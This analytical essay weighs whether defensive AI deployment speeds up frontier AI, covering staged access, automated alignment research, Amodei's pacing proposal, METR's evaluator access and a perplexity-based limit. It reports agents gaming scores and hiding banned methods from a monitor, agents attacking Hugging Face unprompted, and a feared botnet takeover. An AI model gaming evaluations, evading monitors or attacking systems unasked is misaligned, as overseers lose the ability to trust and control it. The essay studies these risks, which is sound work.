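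Developers hold back more now than the commenter thought they did in 2024. Anthropic and OpenAI both give up sales, at least for a while, when they stage access to their strongest models. By Trammell's reasoning, risk compensation is a more serious concern for models with strong hacking skills than it was for the chatbots of 2024, because developers now exercise some caution that they could relax.

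Staged access relies on a planned form of risk compensation. Defenders repair their systems during their head start, and the developer then releases the capability more widely because the world is better prepared. This is reasonable if the developer waits for the repairs. But when Anthropic extended Mythos 5 to corporate security teams in August, most of the flaws it had reported to open-source maintainers still had no known patch. This suggests that the release date depended on something other than completed repairs, such as customer demand, better safeguards or the approach of rival models. It doesn't show that Anthropic was careless, because companies that use a model to defend themselves need access before the repairs are finished.

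If those other pressures mostly determine when developers release their models, better hospital defences won't speed up releases much, and most of the protection will last. A developer's internal record of a release decision could settle this if it showed whether anybody had argued that society was now well enough defended to take the risk, but companies rarely publish such records.

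## The case that defensive deployment is nearly always worth it

Defenders of selective acceleration can accept that a protective tool slightly speeds up frontier AI development and tempts some developers to take more risk. They still think it is nearly always worth deploying, because a timely defence can prevent an irreversible disaster.

### Getting the defence ready before the threat

Suppose AI makes it much easier to design a dangerous virus, and a system that screens DNA orders would stop most people from building one. If the screening is ready a month after the design ability, the world is exposed for a month. Speeding up only the screening by 60 days would have it ready a month before the design ability. Speeding up both by 2.6 days, the earlier estimate of the speedup from 1% more frontier compute, would still leave the world exposed for a month.

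Nobody knows whether the screening or the threat will come first. If the screening is equally likely to arrive at any time from a year before the threat to a year after it, deploying it 60 days earlier has about an 8% chance (60 days out of 730) of changing the order. If the threat also arrives 2.6 days sooner and the screening gains nothing from that, the chance falls only to 7.9%.

Forethought thinks even small speed-ups could be crucial for this reason. Lizka Vaintrob, who wrote the proposal with Owen Cotton-Barratt, argued in a podcast that a month matters more when AI is improving quickly, because a tool can improve more in that month. She also recalled research from about 2023 in which fine-tuning and better prompts and surrounding software improved models by as much as if they had been trained with 5 to 30 times more compute.

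The argument for getting defences in place before a threat arrives is strongest when the threat starts at a fairly definite time and could do irreversible damage. It is weaker for hospital security, because criminals already attack hospitals. If a tool that finds security flaws arrives 60 days sooner, a hospital gets 60 more days of protection, which is useful but doesn't put the defence ahead of the threat.

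### Acting without anyone's permission

A hospital network can buy a tool that finds software flaws without persuading anyone else to do the same. Delaying a dangerous application is harder, because one developer can build what ten others have given up, and another investor may replace one who withdraws. Forethought also expects speeding up to meet less opposition than slowing down. Almost everyone can support a useful tool, whereas people who want to slow a technology have to oppose others who sincerely want it and would lose real benefits if it were delayed.

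*Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* points out that when groups are free to act alone, the world probably gets more speed-ups than it should. The most optimistic group can go ahead even if everyone else thinks it is making a mistake. This is a bigger problem for a new hacking agent than for hospital repairs, which do little damage if the optimists are wrong.

Speeding up AI may also meet more opposition now than when Forethought published its proposal in March 2025. Frances (2026) reports in *Crypto Bubble Check* that on 3 November 2026 voters in ten American states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, 28 of which proposed limits on building. Few of those voters would object to a hospital buying security software, but they might well object to a national programme that also makes data centres easier to build.

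Refusing to deploy can also leave the same models to less careful users. Hospitals that turn down a model already on sale lose its protection, while criminals can probably still get something similar within months. Buterin makes the related point in *d/acc* that, outside a totalitarian world, whoever cheats most on a slowdown gets ahead, though he counts nuclear non-proliferation as a success so far. The argument for deployment is much weaker for a model that nobody has trained yet, because careless users can't get it either.

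### Where Forethought and Buterin differ

Buterin argued in *My techno-optimism* (2023) that the direction of technological progress matters as well as its speed, and that profit-seeking companies won't find the best direction by themselves. Forethought's proposal rests on much the same idea, but Vaintrob describes it as narrower. It covers only AI and focuses on threats to humanity's survival, while Buterin also wants better air filters, open-source vaccines and tools for judging what is true online.

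They differ more over who should control the defences. Buterin wants technology that keeps people safe even if the people in charge are not "the good guys". Forethought is more willing to work through those in charge, for example by persuading governments and AI companies to reserve computing power for chosen applications. It also suggests AI systems that could verify treaties and perhaps enforce them, though it warns that some of these tools could help a small group hold on to power.

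This disagreement affects hospitals because, under staged access, Anthropic decides which defenders get its strongest model first. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reports that Buterin opposes a closed race in which safety-minded laboratories try to get ahead of less trusted developers and then push for a worldwide halt. He wants more people to have defensive tools and open-weight models. His approach would spread power more widely, but defenders would lose their head start.

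Buterin has also become keener than Forethought on slowing down. In November 2026 he called a slowdown in building larger data centres "quite net good", Frances reports. He expects better algorithms to let today's data centres do within four years what bigger ones could do in two. People could use the extra time to prepare for cyberattacks and biological threats. He also thinks slowing AI by a year would slow science by much less than a year, because many other things hold research back. If he is right that the slowdown could delay some capabilities by up to two years, cancelling the full delay would take about 280 deployments that each brought the frontier forward by 2.6 days.

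### A break-even calculation

The following calculation is original, and its inputs are illustrative. Suppose a deployment makes a defence arrive *D* days sooner and the frontier *F* days sooner. It does more good than harm if

*D* × value of a day of the defence > *F* × value of a day of frontier delay.

If *D* is 60 days and *F* is 2.6 days, deployment is a net loss only if a day of frontier delay is worth more than about 23 days of that defence (60 / 2.6). The 2.6 days correspond to about $400 million a year of extra compute at Anthropic, which is what 200 hospital networks would pay at $2 million each.

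| Case | Defence sooner | Frontier sooner | Deployment loses if a day of frontier delay is worth more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 hospital networks | 60 days | 2.6 days | 23 days of the defence |
| The same, but the defence gains little time | 5 days | 2.6 days | 1.9 days of the defence |
| A whole sector of 1,000 networks | 60 days | 13 days | 4.6 days of the sector's defence |
| 200 networks, and AI research runs 1% faster for a year | 60 days | 6.3 days | 9.5 days of the defence |
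| 200 networks, and AI research runs 10% faster for a year | 60 days | 39 days | 1.5 days of the defence |

The five-day case should be rare. If the hospitals would have bought the same tool five days later anyway, the push adds only five days of revenue and hardly affects the frontier. The full 2.6 days apply only if the push raises spending permanently. This could happen if a government committed to an expensive tool when a cheap one offering the same protection was due five days later.

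When the whole sector adopts, the margin falls from 23 days to 4.6 only because each day of defence protects five times as many hospitals, so sector-wide adoption is better than the smaller margin suggests. The verdict would change if a sector-wide programme reassured investors so much that the frontier arrived 120 days sooner, because deployment would then not be worth it if a day of frontier delay was worth more than half a day of the whole sector's defence.

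A day of frontier delay could be worth far more than 23 days of hospital security, so a margin of 23 may not be enough. Suppose a year's delay would lower the chance of human extinction by one percentage point. A day's delay would then lower it by 1 in 36,500, which would save about 225,000 of the 8.2 billion people alive today on average. Bringing the frontier forward by 2.6 days would cause about 580,000 deaths on average, far more than 60 days of better security at 200 hospital networks could prevent. Even a single network's purchase, which would bring the frontier forward by 19 minutes, would cause about 3,000.

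Someone who values delay that highly should therefore reject the hospital programme unless it also makes a catastrophe less likely. A defence against catastrophe can pass the test much more easily, because it has to lower the risk of extinction by only about 1 in 14,000 to make up for 2.6 days. The DNA screening had a 7.9% chance of changing the order of events, so it would break even if having it in time rather than late lowered extinction risk by about 0.09 percentage points.

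For anyone seriously worried about extinction, the calculation supports Forethought's short list of applications much better than it supports accelerating every useful tool. Someone who expects a year's delay to do little for safety, or to postpone important cures, can also approve the hospital programme.

### Automated alignment research

Forethought hopes that automating alignment research could turn a problem that people can't solve in time into one that mostly requires enough computing power. But an AI system that can do safety research can probably do other AI research, so this application is very close to the frontier.

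In an early experiment, Anthropic gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a shared forum and asked them to find better ways for weak models to supervise stronger ones. A larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), tested whether agents could fix ten known faults in AI models, including deception, flattery and giving in to harmful requests.

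For each fault, other agents first surveyed the research literature. Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results, and submitted its code to a monitor. The monitor rejected methods that used test data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model. Each approved method was used to train a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes on one chip. The agents then shared their scores and tried again.

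Chen and colleagues scored each method on three to five benchmarks by the share of the possible improvement it achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

For example, raising a score from 40% to 70% closes half the gap. They combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so an agent couldn't succeed by improving one score and ignoring the rest. They also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

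Anthropic reports that the best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the top method also improved the score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Most of the gains held up in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues also gave 28 experienced safety researchers up to eight hours each to propose ideas. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven faults for which people made proposals, after 6.4 hours on average. However, the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, so it partly reflects luck. In its summary, Anthropic says that the agents closed 85% of the deception gap, while six researchers' ideas closed 20% on average. This compares the agents' best methods with typical human ones. Anthropic also says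 that the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human idea.

The most relevant test for frontier development used a weaker model to align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours choosing training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. With only about 2,400 examples, it closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released version after Anthropic's full alignment training. The early version had already received some alignment training, so Sonnet 5 wasn't responsible for all of its alignment.

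Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance. A few agents tried to hide a banned method from the monitor. None of this cheating produced a method that the paper reports, though a future agent might hide its cheating better.

These results are good evidence that agents can help fix known, measurable faults, but much weaker evidence that they can establish whether a new model is safe. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated research could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment even if no agent is trying to sabotage it. Researchers can't release a dangerous model to see what it does, so they have to rely on indirect tests and judge what the results mean, which people do badly. Agents trained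 to win human approval will also tend to make the mistakes that people are least likely to notice.

Combining the tests is also difficult. Suppose each of ten tests has a 50% chance of missing a dangerous model. All ten would miss it only once in 1,024 cases if their errors were independent, but half the time if they shared the same blind spot. Bowkis and colleagues warn that agents built from the same model are especially likely to share blind spots, and more research from those agents could make people more confident without making them safer.

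Safety could also fall behind because capability research is easier to automate. A developer can train a model, measure its performance and try again, while some alignment failures may only appear after a model has worked independently for days. Chen and colleagues share this concern. If better research agents made alignment research 20% faster and capability research 30% faster, safety would fall behind by about five weeks' worth of research at today's pace each year. Agents that improve only safety tests and monitoring would avoid much of this problem. But Anthropic has published the software for its automated researchers, and somebody could probably use a similar system to raise capability scores by replacing the safety benchmarks with capability ones.

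Automated alignment research is the application with the most to gain from an early start, but it is also one of the hardest to speed up without speeding up capability research too. The benefit could be enormous even if deployment advances the frontier by weeks. But "nearly always worth it" is too strong unless the people deploying the agents can show that they help safety research more than capability research.

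### Agents for general software work

The case for speeding up the deployment of general coding agents is weaker. They protect people when a bank or hospital uses them to repair its software, but companies already pay heavily for them, so a deliberate push may bring adoption forward by only weeks. The same agents also help AI developers build the next model.

Suppose a subsidy for better coding agents makes repairs arrive 14 days sooner, but also brings the frontier forward by 2.6 days through revenue and makes AI research 1% faster for a year. The subsidy breaks even if a day of frontier delay is worth about 2.2 days of defence. If research becomes 10% faster instead, the break-even point falls to about 0.4 days of defence, so the subsidy does more harm than good even if a day of delay is worth only half a day of defence.

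Buying a finished agent would avoid most of that harm. In the podcast, Vaintrob's interviewer doubted that people worried about catastrophic risk could add much to a very large cybersecurity industry. Vaintrob replied that governments and biotechnology companies still invest too little in security. Helping them use existing agents would protect organizations that the market underserves, and would probably speed up AI research much less than training a better agent.

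### Tools that need an unreleased frontier model

Some defences need a model that nobody can buy yet. If a developer has already trained that model and is holding it back, as Anthropic was with Mythos Preview in April 2026, staged access can be very worthwhile, because defenders gain time without anyone training a new model.

The claim that defensive deployment is nearly always worth it doesn't cover a defence, such as protecting hospitals, that needs a model nobody has trained yet. That defence can't come sooner unless the frontier does too. Moving both forward by 60 days gives a break-even point of one, so deployment loses if a day of frontier delay is worth more than a day of the defence. Attackers may also get a similar model 60 days sooner, which would cancel much of the benefit. Defenders should first find out how much they can get from existing models with better software and training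 data.

### Critics who oppose any speed-up

Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible. He thinks many years of slowdown are needed to make the risk very small, and doubts that using AI to speed up safety research would shorten this to a year or two. He wants the United States to use the pause to seek an agreement with China. If that failed, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China. Amodei, whom he is answering, considers a pause infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and AI offers great benefits.

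*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* calls it "obviously bad" to speed up public progress towards AGI if the chance of catastrophe exceeds 10%. It argues that exceptions need strong justification because money and prestige already encourage people to find arguments for advancing AI. A commenter who had worked on alignment at DeepMind replied that he and his colleagues felt more pressure in the opposite direction, including discomfort that they might be contributing to a disaster.

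Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how much of the 10% risk it would remove. On the earlier arithmetic, a year's delay has to lower extinction risk by at least 0.04 percentage points to be worthwhile if it postpones the medical technologies on Trefethen's list, and by at least 0.73 points if it postpones an end to all deaths. If ten years of delay would steadily remove the whole 10% risk, each year would remove one point, and the critics would be right that faster frontier development does net harm in both cases. If ten years would remove only a twentieth of the risk, each year would remove 0.05 points, which barely justifies postponing the technologies on Trefethen's list.

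A high estimate of the risk is not enough to justify rejecting every defensive deployment. Suppose the chance of extinction is 90% and ten years of delay would steadily remove all of it. Bringing the frontier forward by 2.6 days would then add about 0.06 percentage points of risk, so a defence that removed 0.1 percentage points would still be worth deploying. To reject every deployment, critics would also have to believe that no available defence could lower the risk by even that much.

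## Ways to deploy AI widely without speeding up the frontier

Some critics would stop objecting to a hospital network buying a flaw-finding tool if the purchase didn't help a developer build the next frontier model. The network can partly avoid giving that help by choosing a different product. Governments can attach conditions to their contracts or set chips aside for defenders. Developers can agree to improve their best models more slowly while hospitals learn to use existing ones.

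### Older and open-weight models

For everyday work, last year's model is often good enough. Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025) cites a report by The Information that OpenAI was finding in late 2025 that improvements to its models mattered little to the average ChatGPT user. A hospital that wants help with letters and rotas probably doesn't need a frontier model either. Security is a harder case, because Mythos Preview found Firefox flaws that an older Claude model had missed, and attackers will use the strongest model they can get.

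If the hospital network buys an older Claude model at half the price, its spending brings the frontier forward by about 10 minutes instead of 19. If it runs an open-weight model on its own machines, it pays the developer no fee, and the developer no longer sees how staff use the model. But the network then has to find chips and engineers, and accept a model whose cyber skills are four to seven months behind those of the best closed models.

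Using a model that anyone can already download gives criminals nothing new, unlike paying a company to release a stronger one.

Developers can also frustrate the buyer by retiring older closed models. In November thezvi urged Anthropic not to retire Claude Opus 4.5, which was then about a year old. A large buyer could demand a contract that keeps a model available for five years, but the developer would charge for the chips and upkeep.

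### Specialised tools

A tool that does only one job, such as screening DNA orders, gives a frontier developer little money and few reusable skills. But many products that look specialised are a general model with a database and a good interface. If the supplier of a $2 million hospital tool pays Anthropic a third of the fee for the underlying model, the purchase still makes frontier advances arrive about 6 minutes sooner.

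The buyer therefore has to ask which model the product uses, how much the model's developer receives and who may train on the results. The supplier could later switch models, so the contract should require it to report changes.

Somebody also has to pay for a specialised tool's training data, and a hospital might need a dozen such tools to replace one general subscription. Specialised tools can be worthwhile for antibiotics or DNA screening, but they are less promising for finding software flaws, which requires much the same programming skill that makes general models useful.

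### Conditions in public contracts

A government that buys AI for hospitals can forbid the developer from training on the hospitals' code and corrections, which blocks one way for skills to reach the next model. It can also set conditions unrelated to hospitals, such as access for outside evaluators or regular figures on how fast the company's models are improving. These conditions make the developer's revenue depend on better behaviour without reducing that revenue.

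One contract gives a buyer little leverage. A $200 million contract is about 0.3% of Anthropic's annualised third-quarter revenue, and the company has refused terms from a customer as large as the Pentagon. Buyers would have more leverage if every agency and publicly funded hospital set the same conditions. That would leave fewer bidders and probably raise prices, and hospitals would stay exposed during the negotiations. An administration could also use the same leverage to demand fewer safeguards, as the Pentagon did.

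A developer could meet a condition that covers only the hospital's model and carry on as before with the models it doesn't release. Unreleased models were behind much of Anthropic's recent progress, so the condition needs to cover the company's internal development too.

### Reserved compute

Forethought suggests persuading those who control computing power to set some of it aside for protective uses. This would give defenders more capacity and slow the frontier a little. For example, if a developer's compute grows fourfold a year and the developer gives defenders a tenth of its research compute, it reaches each new level of research compute about 28 days later than it otherwise would (ln(1/0.9) / ln(4) ≈ 0.076 years).

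The developer can cancel the delay by buying 11% more chips. It could also count security work it already planned to do towards the tenth, and to catch this an auditor would have to know how it used its chips before the promise. Publicly owned computers, such as those Britain is adding, are easier to reserve because no frontier team depends on them. But the government has to buy the chips, and some may stand idle between emergencies.

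### Amodei's three steps

Under all these measures, wider use of AI can still speed up the frontier in some way. But while a limit on frontier progress holds, extra revenue, better training data and political favour can't bring the next level of capability any sooner. A limit could also have a much larger effect than the other measures. If it returned Anthropic to its pace before October 2025, the company would lose nearly eleven months' worth of progress a year, measured at that old pace.

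Dario Amodei proposed such limits on 12 September 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. In 2023 he thought a slowdown made little sense, because researchers couldn't learn much about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones of that time. By 2026 he had changed his mind, because AI was advancing "drastically faster", mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

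His plan has three steps, which developers and governments needn't take strictly in order.

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess how it trains its models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress".
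3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Amodei wants companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and evaluators to confirm that they have. He says pacing doesn't mean halting training. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which doesn't slow anything by itself but is meant to let outsiders check whether a company keeps to a limit once one exists.

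Sam Altman said OpenAI also supported evaluators with this kind of access. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed Amodei's wider call, while Donald Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed it, according to The Indian Express.

### Six evaluators at Anthropic

Anthropic began to carry out the first step on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may criticise these redactions in public, but may not reveal what was redacted.

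METR has the highest of the three levels of access that Anthropic gives evaluators. Evaluators at the middle level see less but can still publish without approval. Those at the lowest level do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, started at the lowest level by reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that the company is working with Accenture and talking to Hugging Face.

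UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reported that month that OpenAI had promised a similar scheme. The White House accord gives all six signatories until the end of the year to hire an outside auditor, although that auditor may see much less than METR does.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. It is funded by donations and takes no payment from developers, though they give it free use of their models.

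Its size is a problem too. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," the security specialist Jacob Krell says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Amodei had compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but Krell points out that large banks get teams of them, with rotating staff and decades of practice. METR can't easily send more people because it has struggled to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*.

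METR is close to Anthropic but has still criticised it. In May, METR wrote that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. But Gyges is right that Anthropic could end METR's access, which a bank can't do to its regulator. A law requiring this access would fix the problem, and Amodei has called on governments to require other frontier companies to match Anthropic's commitment.

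### How METR found that Anthropic had doubled its pace

On 5 November METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The finding came from a separate project that Anthropic had set in motion before Amodei's essay and that ran from 12 August to 29 October.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR relied on most heavily. According to thezvi, the evidence left in the public report centres on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. METR compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025 and got a ratio of 1.9. NewsBreak's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that Anthropic's models made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the previous two years. METR also used interviews, staff surveys and records of how efficiently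 Anthropic trains its models.

Anthropic finished training three unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October. They matter because, as thezvi notes, someone looking only at public models could still argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. A public measure of pace that covers only released products could therefore miss a speed-up for months.

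Anthropic's estimates had been rising towards METR's. Its September report on Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, and its report on Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7. According to Infobae, METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. METR also agrees with Amodei that AI's help is now the main cause of the acceleration. It disagrees most clearly with Anthropic's public risk report from August, which it said understated the acceleration.

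Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic cofounder who oversees its scaling policy, replied that he shared many of METR's conclusions, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He stood by the redactions, though he accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. According to ETV Bharat, he promised a company analysis "in the coming weeks" that would cover where Anthropic stands against its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties its safeguards to its models' abilities. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed that policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

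The finding shows how fast Anthropic was moving when Amodei asked for limits. It doesn't show that Anthropic broke a promise, because he had asked for limits that everybody would share, and most of the year that METR measured came before his essay. Anthropic also warned investors in its prospectus that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines" (quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

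METR saw no shortage of compute, data or ideas that would stop progress in the next 12 months. It isn't confident about this, because its view of the obstacles changed several times during the project.

### OpenAI's proposed yardstick

To agree on a limit, companies need something to measure. In late November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text before its developer trains it for particular jobs.

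OpenAI calculates log-perplexity using text kept out of the model's training data, in this case from its own code. It records the probability *p* that the model gave to each token that actually came next. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln(*p*), so a lower score means better predictions. A score of 0.76 corresponds to a typical probability of exp(−0.76), or 47%.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token | OpenAI model | What appeared at about that score |
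|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 | 47% | A recent model, not named | Important new results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | None yet | Unknown |

The probabilities in the table follow from the scores in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree not to pass a certain score until they reach a concrete safety milestone, such as a successor to today's method of monitoring a model's written reasoning. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out that he didn't name a first limit or a date.

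Amodei wants to limit the rate of progress, whereas Pachocki would let companies go as fast as they like until they reach a threshold, then have them wait. An evaluator can more easily check whether a company has reached a threshold than how fast it is progressing. But companies can keep buying chips while they wait. If compute still grows fourfold a year, they will have four times as much to use when a one-year wait ends. Pachocki also proposes successive thresholds, which would limit how far companies could jump ahead after each wait.

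Perplexity is also an incomplete measure of progress. Pachocki admits that it doesn't measure the effect of step-by-step reasoning, which has greatly improved models. thezvi observes that OpenAI's perplexity scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A limit set in 2023 slightly below GPT-4's score might therefore have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress up to late 2025.

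Microsoft followed with a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model. That figure is comparable because Microsoft used OpenAI's test text and divides text into tokens the same way. Other companies would need a neutral test and a measure that doesn't depend on how they divide the text. A limit would also reverse the usual incentive to cheat, because a company near the limit would want its model to look less capable. It could leave code out of the early training and add it later, when the test wouldn't measure its effect.

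Anthropic had published no comparable figures when thezvi wrote. He suggests securities law may be the reason, since the company can say little about itself until the quiet period after its stock market listing ends on 14 December.

OpenAI's scores improved steeply in 2026. Pachocki attributes this mostly to long-term research and spending on compute, and less to automation, while METR attributes about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration to AI. The two companies may differ, or the two estimates may measure different things. If Pachocki is right about OpenAI, customers' money contributed more to its recent progress than METR's work on Anthropic would suggest.

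### Why companies may not hold back

A fast-growing company loses a lot by waiting. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) calculated that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Anthropic has promised suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars based on such growth, and since November it has also had to answer to public shareholders.

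However, a limit shared by AI companies would hurt each of them less than pausing alone, because customers couldn't leave for a rival with a newer model. Customers would stay with older models for longer, and companies could still grow by getting more hospitals to use them. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh the public interest against profit. Investors who paid for rapid improvement would still be disappointed.

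It is also doubtful whether rivals would join. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* asks whether Anthropic, now a listed company, and the developers of open-weight models would accept a shared limit. Chinese developers have little reason to respect a limit that American companies set among themselves. The leading companies are four to seven months ahead in cyber skills, and if they stopped advancing for longer than their lead, others could overtake them. Catching up may take somewhat longer than that, since followers would have less to copy if the frontier slowed.

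Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that coordination among democracies alone isn't enough to address a worldwide danger. It calls for a United Nations process on verifying limits and a body with authority to restrict the most dangerous systems. Such a body would have more legitimacy than a group of American companies, but governments would probably take years to create it. Talks between the United States and China are further along, though they haven't produced any limit on AI progress.

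American antitrust law generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products, so companies that want to slow down together risk breaking the law. Four customers have already sued over an alleged slowdown. Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination would need government support. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act could provide it, since it lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and gives them a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this power in 2020 for medical supplies. A law that imposed the same limit on every developer would avoid the antitrust problem because the companies wouldn't have to agree on anything. Either route would require an administration that wants a slowdown, and Trump has opposed one.

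A limit on new models does not stop people from misusing open-weight models they have already downloaded, or from improving them with further training. Spreading existing models widely is therefore safer when they are closed, or when their dangerous skills are weak enough for defenders to handle. Open weights do make a limit easier to check, because an inspector with a secret test text can measure a downloaded base model without asking its developer for access. But by then the developer has released the model, so a limit on open-weight models would only work if the inspector could test them before release.
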